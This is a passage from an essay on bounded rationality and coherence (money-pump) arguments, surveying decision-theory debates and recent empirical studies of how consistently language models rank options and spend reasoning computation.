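V depends on everything that happens while the program runs, including a loss on time in a chess tournament, so the definition needs no separate penalty for time spent thinking. Some program always satisfies the definition, because a machine's memory can hold only finitely many different programs. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs. Most don't play chess, but at least one has the best expected results under tournament rules.

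Russell and Subramanian could construct such programs for simple cases. For example, an agent might have three procedures, which give decisions of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 after 2, 5 and 7 seconds. A deadline is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, without notice, and the agent must then act on the best answer it has. If it runs only the most accurate procedure, it has a 30% chance of finishing, so the expected quality of its decision is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it runs the quickest and then the middle one, it has a 50% chance of being interrupted with only the 0.2 answer and a 30% chance of reaching the 0.5 answer, which gives an expected quality of 0.25. No other sequence does better, so the best program in this case can leave out the most accurate procedure.

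They also simulated a mail-sorting machine that had to read each postcode before the next letter arrived. It could choose from 40 neural networks of different speeds. At six letters a minute, the best sequence of networks achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network on the same hardware.

Exact bounded optimality is fragile, since a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore defined a looser standard, asymptotic bounded optimality. Let V*(l, M, n, **E**) be the worst result that program l obtains in any environment of complexity n, and let kM be a version of the machine that is k times faster. Program l meets the standard if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

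V*(l, kM, n, **E**) ≥ V*(l′, M, n, **E**)

for every rival program l′ and every n greater than n₀. In other words, once environments are complex enough, a constant increase in speed makes up for whatever is wrong with the program. Computer scientists forgive constant factors in the same way when they compare algorithms.

The looser standard also allows one program to work under many kinds of time pressure. The program runs procedures suited to deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more seconds, one after another. In the example with three procedures, it needs a machine four times faster. On that machine, it reaches quality 0.2 after half a second and 0.7 after 2.75 seconds, while the best program for the original machine reaches 0.2 after two seconds and 0.5 after seven.

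In this framework, satisficing is one kind of program among many. Russell and Subramanian argued that Simon's work described real decision makers well but gave designers no general method, because only the aspiration level could vary while the rest of the agent's design stayed fixed. Game theorists had meanwhile found that cooperation can be stable in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when players choose among programs instead of actions.

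Designing a boundedly optimal agent is still hard. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* examines planning with partial observation when the policy must have a short description. Finding the best short policy is complete for a class called NP^PP, for which nobody knows an efficient method either. Russell and Subramanian conceded that exact bounded optimality would be hard to achieve beyond simple agents, and they expected learning to play a large part in finding good designs. Like the robot, the designer must also decide when to stop searching. But the designer can search before the agent is deployed. Spending a month choosing between three and four seconds of planning doesn't delay the robot in the corridor, and the robot can use the answer thousands of times. The result is only as good as the designer's guess about **E**, though, and a robot tuned for one building may plan for far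 too long in another.

### Behaving as if

Economists usually reply that the theory never claimed that anyone performs the calculations. The usual illustration, associated with Milton Friedman, is an expert billiards player. A physicist could predict the player's shots well by solving equations for angles and friction, even if the player knew no mathematics. Consumers and firms may likewise behave *as if* they maximised. In his Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and other distinguished economists had excluded the study of how people actually decide from economics.

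The defence works for billiards because an expert player has taken thousands of similar shots and seen at once where each ball went, and players who kept missing would not have become experts. An observer can reasonably predict what an agent will do by working out what would be best if practice, competition or training has corrected the agent's behaviour many times on much the same problem, and the problem is small enough for the agent to find good solutions. Advertising auctions may meet these conditions, but the robot's first day in a strange building does not.

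The "as if" defence also doesn't get around the complexity results, which limit what an agent can do by any method, conscious or not. A trained program that quickly behaved as if it had solved every planning problem with partial observation would be the kind of fast method that complexity theorists doubt exists. The defence is also of little use to someone building an agent, who has to supply an actual procedure.

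A related defence treats the perfect maximiser as a standard to approach. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* compares it to a physicist's frictionless model, which is false but informative. To show how far away the ideal can be, the article gives the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's example of an agent with 140 logically independent beliefs. Checking them for consistency would mean going through 2¹⁴⁰ combinations of truth values, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Defenders can say that an agent which checks more of its beliefs is more rational than one which checks fewer. I don't think this holds in general, because the robot that plans for 9.2 seconds chooses a route closer to the perfect maximiser's than the robot that stops at 3.2, but ends up with a seventh of the value.

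Resource-rational analysis, which the psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths set out in 2020, keeps the idea of maximisation but takes the effort of thinking into account. As Benthall and Lujan describe it in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), the agent's utility function explicitly includes a penalty for using cognitive resources, and the agent chooses a policy that balances this penalty against expected results. Psychologists can then explain an apparently careless shortcut as a sensible way to save effort. Benthall and Lujan extend the approach to memory. Standard models of partial observation assume that the agent forms its beliefs perfectly from everything it has seen, whereas theirs allow what the agent remembers to be part of the decision problem.

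Almost any shortcut is optimal under some penalty for thinking, just as any shopping trip is optimal under some utility function. Calling a shortcut optimal therefore explains behaviour only if the researcher measures the penalty independently, or fits it to one task and uses it to predict behaviour on another.

### Do reasoning models spend computation sensibly?

Many language models now write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes their use of computation visible. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, lists runaway resource use among the recurring failures of deployed agents. He points out that an operating system can cap what a program uses but cannot represent whether continuing is worthwhile.

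*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, 2026) measures how far models fall short of the best available answers. It samples 64 responses to each prompt and subtracts their average utility from that of a "rational" benchmark. In one set of conversations, with a separate model as judge, the benchmark scored 0.713, the small Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.492, and the much larger Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.590. Longer chains of reasoning narrowed the gap, but with diminishing returns, much as in the robot example.

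I think calling this gap irrationality goes too far. For conversations, the benchmark was a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For mathematics and code, it was a perfect score, so the measure is just the error rate. A small model could make the best possible use of its capacity and still score badly against both benchmarks. The measure also leaves out the computation spent on reasoning, so we can't use it to judge when a model should have stopped.

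Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models change their method as a problem grows, which is closer to Simon's question. They generated 3,000 puzzles. Each listed 3 to 16 on/off variables and a series of trials with their outcomes, and the model had to find the two variables that determined the outcome. One method is to test each pair of variables against all the trials. This requires little memory, but the number of pairs rises from 3 to 120 as the variables increase from 3 to 16. The other method is to go through the trials and eliminate the pairs each one rules out, which requires keeping track of all the remaining pairs.

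The experiment used two DeepSeek models and two Qwen models, with one of each pair trained for reasoning. Another language model classified the methods they used, and it agreed with human labels on 86 of 100 test cases. The models mostly tested pairs on small puzzles and shifted towards elimination as the number of pairs grew. Each additional trial reduced the odds of elimination by about 14%. When the outcome depended on whether the two variables differed, the shift was weaker, and it was almost absent in the Qwen models. Elimination is slower on such puzzles, so there is less to gain from it. The reasoning models also wrote more on harder puzzles and stayed accurate.

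Hu and colleagues see this as strong evidence that resource rationality emerges without an explicit reward for saving computation. The models did adapt sensibly to the structure of the puzzles. But the experiment didn't penalize thinking, so it can't show that they stopped at the right time. A model that wrote five times more than necessary on every puzzle could have produced the same pattern. Puzzle size also left most of the variation in method unexplained. The best statistical model had a pseudo-R² of 0.16, on a scale where 0 means the predictors don't help.

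Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, did put a price on effort. Their motivating case was an agent asked to replace one icon on a web page with another that was already in the project. It could spend several minutes rereading files it had seen before in order to change two lines. Yin and Feng defined the cost of a job as a weighted sum of time, text processed, tool calls and files opened, and measured waste as

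(actual cost − minimum cost) / minimum cost,

so that a score of 4 means the agent spent five times what the job required.

The proposed remedy is close to satisficing. The agent first estimates which files and steps a task needs, tries the smallest plan that might work, and widens its search only if the result fails a check. On 121 simulated editing tasks, this policy and the strongest of the alternatives both succeeded every time, but this policy cost 85% less and opened 92% fewer files. It also cost 16% less than a policy that adapted how much it retrieved to the task. In the simulation, the agent could always make the edit once it had the right information, so these figures compare policies and don't measure the performance of any deployed agent. In a smaller test, in which GPT-4o edited a real software library, there was less excess reading than in the simulation. The estimate-first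 policy was still the fastest and cheapest, with a similar success rate, and its one failure came from the provider's limit on requests, not from a bad edit.

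## Would an agent that is not a utility maximiser be exploited?

An agent that can't compute its best action might still have reason to obey the axioms of expected utility theory, if breaking them leads to large losses. The strongest argument for the classical model is that an agent that breaks the axioms will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards, so capable agents would come to obey them.

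Steve Omohundro brought this argument into the discussion of advanced AI. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he predicted that self-improving systems would be driven to clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. His reason, given in Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), was that any agent that doesn't behave as if it maximises expected utility is open to exploitation. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He borrowed Omohundro's example of someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose, and who will therefore waste a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky granted that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. But he argued that if a machine is much cleverer than we are, we may be unable to spot its remaining mistakes,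 so it will look consistent to us.

### Three contracts and a corrupt dean

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has worked out the argument in most detail. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), he imagines a new professor choosing among contracts for an assistant, associate or full professorship. She prefers the associate post to the assistant one, and the full post to the associate one, because each step up brings enough prestige to outweigh a small loss of salary. But she prefers the assistant post to the full one because it pays a lot more. The dean charges $20 for each change of contract.

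| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

She now has her original contract and $60 less. As long as each change is worth more than $20 to her, the dean can repeat the process.

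The pump works only if she considers each offer without looking ahead to the next. If she knows all three in advance, she can reason by backward induction. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would mean ending up as a full professor. She would rather stay an assistant professor, so she refuses the second trade. She pays $20 once, for a contract she prefers to her original one.

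Gustafsson answers with a pump that works on people who look ahead. The dean first asks for $20 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer to swap her full professorship for the associate post, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. She knows she would accept the last swap, so she would take the associate post when he offered it, because she prefers it to the assistant one. Refusing to pay would therefore leave her with the associate post, which she likes less than her present contract minus $20. So she pays $20 to keep a post she could have kept for nothing by refusing every offer. If small payments don't change her preferences, the dean can extend the scheme until she pays over a million dollars.

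The money pump shows what is wrong with cyclic preferences. Transitivity rules out more than cycles, because it also applies to indifference. Gustafsson's argument for the full axiom assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

### Is there a theorem behind the argument?

Yudkowsky wrote of "a large family of coherence theorems" that all lead to expected utility. The philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that people cite and concluded, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), that none of them implies the claim the argument depends on, which is that an agent that cannot be described as an expected utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

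Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem give conditions under which a utility function exists, but they aren't about losses. The "Dutch book" arguments show that an agent can be certain to lose money, but only if its probabilities are inconsistent, so they restrict its beliefs and not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that an agent that doesn't maximise utility can be exploited, because it links undominated policies to expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

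The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that any statement of a theorem in plain English leaves out some assumptions. He also offered a theorem about an agent that can say how much it would pay to switch from any possible world to any other. If the agent never loses money overall on a round trip, and it would pay to go from world 1 to world 2 and from 2 to 3, then it must demand money to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles. Shah had already noted that it assumes completeness, because the agent can put a price on every switch. They agreed on the mathematics but still disagreed about how serious a mistake other writers had made.

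### An agent that can't rank everything

Suppose a collector owns a Fabergé egg and a dollar (A+), which she prefers to the egg alone (A). She can't rank either of these against her wedding album (B). If she were indifferent between the egg and the album, she would prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. She doesn't, so she has what decision theorists call a preferential gap, which violates completeness.

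A dealer offers her the album (B) for the egg and the dollar (A+), and she accepts, since she doesn't prefer what she has. Later he offers the egg alone (A) for the album, and she accepts again. She has lost a dollar without ever choosing something she liked less than the alternative.

Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option that is worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, the collector refuses the egg alone and keeps the album, because she has already given up the egg and a dollar. A simpler rule, to trade only for something strictly better, would also have protected her. But it would stop someone who owned only the egg from trading it for the album, even if she knew that the dealer would then offer the egg and a dollar for the album.

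Thornley also proves that his rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming and it reasons backwards from them. Such an agent turns down an option O only if continuing can lead to something that is not worse than O. For the rule to make the agent act against its preferences, the rule would have to forbid X, because X is worse than O, and leave only Y, which is worse than X. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than O. Every option ahead would then be worse than O, so the agent would already have taken O.

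Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for this case. The collector now owns only the egg, and the dealer will make four offers, stopping when she accepts one:

1. She pays $1 and he goes away.
2. She pays $2 and he goes away.
3. She swaps the egg for the album.
4. She swaps the egg for the album and pays $1 as well.

She can't rank the egg against the album minus a dollar, so she might accept the fourth offer. She would take the third offer to avoid that risk. But she can't rank the album against the egg minus $2 either, so she might pay the $2 at the second offer. She foresees this and pays $1 at once.

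Thornley's rule blocks this pump too, since a collector who follows it will not pay a dollar more for an album she has refused at no extra charge. Gustafsson objects that by the fourth offer the cheaper album is gone, and she has no reason to care that she once refused it. This may well show that rationality doesn't require her to follow the rule. But Thornley asks what capable artificial agents will do, and seems to have the better case on that question, because a designer can give a program a rule that rationality doesn't require.

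The rule has drawbacks. The agent has to remember what it has turned down, and an observer can no longer predict its choice from the present options alone. The agent also needs to know which options it will have later. Simon's house seller might refuse $15,000 on the first day and find on the last day that the only offer is $10,000. Selling at that price and keeping the house are both worse than the offer he refused, so the rule forbids both, and he needs another rule for options he didn't expect.

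The collector also differs less from a maximiser than one might expect. Once she has chosen the album over the egg and the dollar, she behaves just as if she had ranked the album first all along. This matters if the aim is only to predict behaviour, as it is in Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Bales suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds for his purposes, though he doesn't work out why.

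Thornley adds that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms depend on completeness, so they all fail without it. This is true of the arguments for the full-strength axioms, but Gustafsson's money pumps against circular preferences and against the pattern of choices that Allais described don't assume completeness, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

### Three ways to handle a plan

Allais's subjects violate the independence axiom. In Gustafsson's simplest example, a person prefers $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

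Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a two-stage lottery. She has a two-in-three chance of reaching the second stage, where a coin toss decides whether she wins $3 million. Her overall chance of winning is one in three, which she likes. A dealer announces that if she reaches the second stage, he will offer her $1 million in place of the toss. He will agree not to make the offer if she pays him $100 now. Whether she pays depends on how she treats her own future choices.

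A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now without asking whether she will carry it out. She keeps the $100 and plans to refuse the million, but at the second stage she prefers the certain million and takes it. She ends up with a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she had ranked below her ticket. A dealer who charged for every swap could leave her even worse off. If she started with that two-in-three chance, she would pay to exchange it for the ticket, then pay again at the second stage to exchange the toss for the million. Whether or not she reached the second stage, she would have less than if she had never traded.

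A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices by backward induction. She knows she would take the million, so refusing to pay would leave her with the prospect she likes less. She therefore pays the dealer $100 for a ticket she already had.

A resolute chooser plans to refuse the million and sticks to that plan, even though she would otherwise prefer to take the money at the second stage. She keeps her ticket and her $100.

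Gustafsson discusses six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the agent refuses the million while preferring it, he argues, she chooses irrationally at that moment. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she concedes that her original preferences were the problem. If adopting a plan makes her unable to depart from it, she has an option that the original problem didn't include, and a version of the problem could attach a high price to that option. And if she simply cares about sticking to plans, she is giving weight to a past decision whose reasons no longer apply.

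These are serious objections to resoluteness as a theory of what a person should do at the second stage. They have less force against a designer, who chooses the program before the first stage. Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality ranks programs by the results of whole runs, and a designer who shared the ticket holder's preferences would install the program that refuses the million, which nobody could money-pump in this way. The designer might still have to give something up to make the commitment reliable, as Gustafsson's third objection suggests.

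There is no true money pump against an agent that violates continuity. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some outcome, and will pay the same to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. The agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so its loss isn't guaranteed, even if the payment looks foolish. Bales doubts that an adversary could exploit this much. If a stranger promised infinite value for £100, an agent that cared about infinite value would ask whether the stranger was lying and whether it had a better use for the money.

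### The objection from triviality

Every agent maximises some utility function, even if it is only one that rewards exactly what the agent did. This includes a professor who pays the dean $60 to end up back where she started. In 2018 Shah used this point to argue that a system can be described as a utility maximiser without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense.

Bales gives a less contrived case. An agent pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Perhaps it wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. Grace (2021) makes a similar point in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* about a traveller whom an airline appears to be money-pumping, since any behaviour might be what somebody wants.

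The claim that advanced agents will maximise expected utility therefore predicts nothing by itself. The threat of exploitation behind the claim also weakens, because an agent that values whole histories can go in circles without being inconsistent. The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguished preferences over states of the world from preferences over entire sequences of states and actions. Consistency is a real restriction on the first kind, but it hardly restricts observable behaviour when preferences are of the second kind.

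Gustafsson addresses this difficulty by treating two outcomes as different only if an agent could rationally care about the difference. He thinks it irrational to care, for its own sake, whether one has been money-pumped. That may be enough for a theory of rationality, but someone predicting a machine's behaviour has to know what the machine cares about. Bales suggests that studying current training methods might help, as might an argument that successful agents will have simple goals.

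*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but holds that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. The most plausible connection is training. Developers usually score a program on results, and a program that gives up resources to end up where it started will score worse than one that stays put. Training will therefore tend to remove this behavior, even if some strange utility function would justify it. This is a good reply, but it depends mostly on the premise about scoring, which no representation theorem establishes.

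Grace likewise thinks that agents face pressure to become consistent, though it isn't logically necessary that they do. An agent may reform itself when it notices that it is losing by its own standards, its makers may select more consistent systems, or less consistent systems may lose out in competition. Ngo replied in the discussion of Grace's post that the claim that agents have reason to become maximisers isn't well defined for real agents. *AI prediction case study 5* objects more narrowly to Omohundro that even if the theorem shows that other agents can exploit a non-maximiser, it doesn't directly follow that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser.

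Bales gives a reason why an agent with cyclic preferences might not want to remove the cycle. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and is training its successor. To remove the cycle, it has to change one of these preferences in the successor, say by making it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to get A instead of C, and the original agent, which prefers C, will regard this as spending money to make things worse.

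### What a real exploiter would need

The dean knows the professor's preferences exactly, controls all three contracts and has an incentive to cheat her. Bales points out that these conditions often fail outside such stories. An agent may have circular preferences about a rare mineral, but only someone who has the mineral can exploit those preferences. He also notes that swindlers seldom exploit the structure of anyone's preferences. They lie, threaten, or trade on better information, and an agent that satisfies every axiom is as vulnerable to those methods as any other.

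The money pump also depends on the victim not learning. After one round, the professor can see that she has her old contract back and $60 less. She could then refuse to pay for any contract she has held before, without deciding which of the three she likes best. This policy would not protect her from a dean who asked for his $20 up front, but he would need to know much more about her than someone who just makes offers and sees which ones she accepts.

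Companies offer some evidence that an agent can survive being exploitable. Many boards decide by majority vote, and Bales shows how this can produce cyclic preferences on a board of three. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Boards still vote despite strong competition, so either they are rarely exploited or voting has advantages that outweigh the losses. Bales also cites the observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than people do, which makes it doubtful that greater intelligence always brings greater consistency.

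Software agents may be easier targets in some respects. Bales mentions that an adversary might obtain an agent's source code. An adversary could also experiment on one copy of a widely used program, find a sequence of offers that works and repeat it on thousands of other copies, which would have no record of the experiments. But a developer who discovers the trick can correct every copy at once. Removing inconsistencies also takes effort that could go into something else, such as a better understanding of the market in which the agent trades.

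Bales ends with the weaker prediction that training will push agents towards approximating a maximiser, mainly in situations they often meet and above all where exploitation is a serious risk. A robot trained on parcel deliveries, for example, might choose its routes very consistently and still pay the dean $60. The pressure should be strongest against cycles, because going in circles wastes resources even when nobody is trying to exploit the agent. It should be much weaker against preferential gaps and violations of independence, since an agent can avoid the known money pumps by remembering what it has refused or by keeping to a plan.

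## Do language models choose as if they had a utility function?

Researchers test whether a language model's choices fit a utility function by offering it many choices and looking for contradictions, much as economists do with people. In these studies, saying that a model prefers an option means only that it tends to choose it.

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5-turbo divide a budget between two goods at 25 different pairs of prices. Its choices came closer to maximising some utility function than those of people who did the same tasks. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the model averaged at least 0.997 in each of four kinds of choice. But when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, its score for sharing money with a stranger fell to 0.698, although the options were the same. In *Utility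 Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to models' choices between pairs of possible events and found coherent rankings, some of which placed people of certain nationalities above others.

### Reading utilities from a model's scores

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models on investment choices. Each prompt described two portfolios, A and B, by their expected return and standard deviation, which measures how widely returns vary. The model had to choose one by answering with a single letter, which was one token (the unit of text that a language model produces at each step).

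Before producing a token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. It then turns the logits into probabilities. If u_A is the logit of "A", then

P(A) = exp(u_A/τ) / [exp(u_A/τ) + exp(u_B/τ) + … ],

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary and τ is the "temperature", a setting that makes the output more or less random. The odds of A against B are therefore exp((u_A − u_B)/τ). If A's logit is 2 higher than B's, the odds are about 7 to 1 at a temperature of 1, and about 55 to 1 at a temperature of 0.5.

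Economists have used the same formula since the 1970s to model human choices. They suppose that a person adds a random disturbance to the utility of each option and picks the one with the highest total. They have to infer a person's utilities from the choices, but if a language model's weights are public, they can read its logits directly and treat them as utilities. Buchanan and Foster did this for seven models. For the other five, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they relied mainly on repeated answers to the same question.

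The formula holds for every language model and every prompt, so satisfying it is not by itself evidence of rationality. Even a model that always favoured the letter A would satisfy it. To have a utility function in any useful sense, a model must also give a portfolio the same value in every prompt, regardless of the alternatives or the portfolio's position in the list. Buchanan and Foster's tests check for this consistency. All scores below range from 0 to 1.

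| Test | What a consistent model does | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | Favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | Passes through indifference as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1.000 for all |
| Transitivity | Favours A over C if it favours A over B and B over C | 0.857 to 1.000 |
| Completeness | Answers with one of the letters on offer | 0.758 to 1.000 |
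| Reflexivity | Gives two identical portfolios the same probability | 0.000 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keeps the same odds between two portfolios when a third, worse than both, joins the list | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The transitivity scores lessen the concern that money pumps could exploit these models. Four models scored 1.000, while random answers would score about 0.5. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score.

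The much lower scores in the last row need careful interpretation. They measure independence of irrelevant alternatives, not von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which concerns lotteries. The condition is also stricter than it sounds. If the third portfolio changes the odds between the first two by a factor of r, the score for that comparison is 2/(1 + r), so a score of 0.122 corresponds to a fifteenfold change. If a model chooses A over B with odds of 999 to 1, and the extra portfolio reduces them to 99 to 1, the score is only 0.18, although the model still picks A over B 99 times in 100.

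Models that choose very decisively can therefore score badly even if their preferences don't change. Gemma 4 31B, whose logits responded most strongly to differences between portfolios, had the lowest score, and Llama 3.1 8B, whose logits responded least, had the highest. Buchanan and Foster also trained otherwise identical models to apply one utility function with different degrees of decisiveness, and a fourfold increase in decisiveness cut the score from 0.95 to 0.50. Decisiveness can't fully explain the scores, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite responded strongly to differences and still scored 0.802. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, which seems right.

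Position bias matters more in practice. When the two portfolios were identical, most of the models put nearly all their probability on one letter. That does an investor no harm, but the bias also affected choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster showed seven models each pair of portfolios twice, with the positions swapped, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was plainly better. It happened in 14% of comparisons where a higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios had about the same fitted utility. The transitivity scores average over both orders, which removes the position bias, but an agent choosing investments for a client will usually see the list only once.

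### How cautious is a model?

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster assumed that a portfolio's utility is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, with estimates from about 0.003 to 0.011.

The estimates of β vary enough to change which portfolio a model would choose. A portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30 has higher utility than one with a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 15 if β is below 4/739, or about 0.0054. Qwen 3 14B, with a β of 0.0033, would take the riskier portfolio, and Ministral 3 8B, with a β of 0.0114, would take the safer one. But when the prompt presented the same kind of figures in a compact table, the estimate for Ministral fell to 0.0043, so it would take the riskier portfolio too. The estimate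 for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002. All the models may be risk-averse, but for some of them the degree of risk aversion depends as much on the layout of the prompt as on who built the model.

Buchanan and Foster also tried to give a model a chosen risk attitude. For each training example, they calculated the logit gap implied by the target utility function and adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B to bring its actual gap closer. They then estimated β from portfolio pairs not used in training. The estimate was 0.00456 for a model trained towards a β of 0.0045, and 0.000087 for one trained towards 0.0001. Position bias almost vanished, though this is less surprising because the training penalised it directly.

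Someone who delegates investment decisions could therefore specify how much risk to take instead of accepting the model's default. This is close to building an agent by writing down its utility function, the approach that Castelfranchi distrusted. It worked well for one narrow kind of choice, but it is unclear whether the trained model would be equally cautious about other choices, such as insurance.

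All the main results describe what a model answers before any reasoning. Buchanan and Foster can read logits as utilities because the model answers with a single letter. If a model first writes several paragraphs, the logits for its final letter depend on that text, and it may value the same portfolio differently each time.

### One ranking or several?

A model can avoid circular choices and still be inconsistent in a subtler way. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare pairs of items from four sets of 50. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city had more inhabitants, and which isotope had the longer half-life. The researchers presented every pair in both orders and in four wordings, and collected repeated answers to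 each version.

Let p_ij be the probability that a model chooses i over j. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that whenever p_ij and p_jk are both at least 1/2,

p_ik ≥ max(p_ij, p_jk).

If every item has one fixed score and the same kind of random noise affects each score at every comparison, a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The gap between the scores of A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so noise should reverse it no more often than it reverses either of them.

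Chawla and colleagues found violations too large for noise to explain in nearly every combination of model and task. In one case the choices formed a cycle, with GPT-OSS 20B sacrificing a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The violations persisted when each wording and order was analyzed separately, though their size varied widely. The average shortfall in p_ik exceeded what noise would produce by about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas, but by only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities.

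Their explanation is that a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose a model uses the ranking A, B, C for 60% of its answers and B, C, A for the rest. It then chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C every time. Strong stochastic transitivity would require it to choose A over C every time, but it does so only 60% of the time. With three rankings, the majority choices can form a cycle, with A chosen over B, B over C, and C over A, as can happen when a three-member board votes.

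To test the idea, they fitted a mixture model. In ranking k, item i has a score θ_ik, and the probability of choosing i over j is

p_ij⁽ᵏ⁾ = α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / [1 + exp(θ_jk − θ_ik)],

where α_k is the share of answers that amount to a coin toss. The overall probability is the average of these, weighted by how often the model uses each ranking. Chawla and colleagues then held back some pairs of items, fitted the mixture to the others, and predicted the missing answers. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ranking, and it did noticeably better on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

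On the moral dilemmas, the estimated number of rankings ranged from 1 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The 4.9 probably shouldn't be taken literally, because the method allowed at most five rankings and was less reliable at recovering that many from artificial data. Describing human answers to the same dilemmas also took more than one ranking. The most common (59% weight) favored protecting children and pregnant women, while another (26%) favored protecting doctors and executives.

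A mixture of rankings does not necessarily mean that a language model contains several sets of values, though Chawla and colleagues describe the model as a "parliament of thoughts". The mixture also appears in answers to factual questions, where the rankings differ because of mistakes rather than values. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one, although Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. The mixture also leaves some inconsistency unexplained. Fitting it to Gemma 4 31B's answers on the moral dilemmas produced only one ranking, yet those answers still violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than noise would allow.

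All of this may be consistent with Buchanan and Foster's high transitivity scores. They test only which option a model is more likely to choose in each pair, so the model that switches between two rankings would pass. Their portfolios also differ in just two numbers, and everyone agrees whether higher or lower is better for each. People in the path of a car differ in age, sex, occupation and whether they are crossing legally, so it is much easier for different considerations to decide different comparisons.

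A newer test gives some reason to doubt the mixture explanation. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical safety. Each model judged all 21 pairs of principles with six sets of examples and in both orders, which gave 60 sets of 21 choices.

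In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the direction of all 21 choices. Coin tosses would do this about once in 400 sets, so the choices were much more consistent than chance. But in only 8 sets, 6 of them from GPT-5.2, the choices followed the ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Swapping the order of the two options changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm moved from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking of seven wrongs.

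Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted a mixture of rankings, but the strictness of the test may explain much of the apparent conflict with Chawla and colleagues. If a model chooses x over y 99% of the time and y over z 99% of the time, at most 2% of its rankings can reverse either pair, so it must choose x over z at least 98% of the time to fit a mixture. A model that does so 97% of the time fails. Wasson and colleagues read exact probabilities from the models and made no allowance for small deviations. Chawla and colleagues asked which of several imperfect descriptions predicted best, so a mixture could beat a single ranking in their comparison and still fail an exact test.

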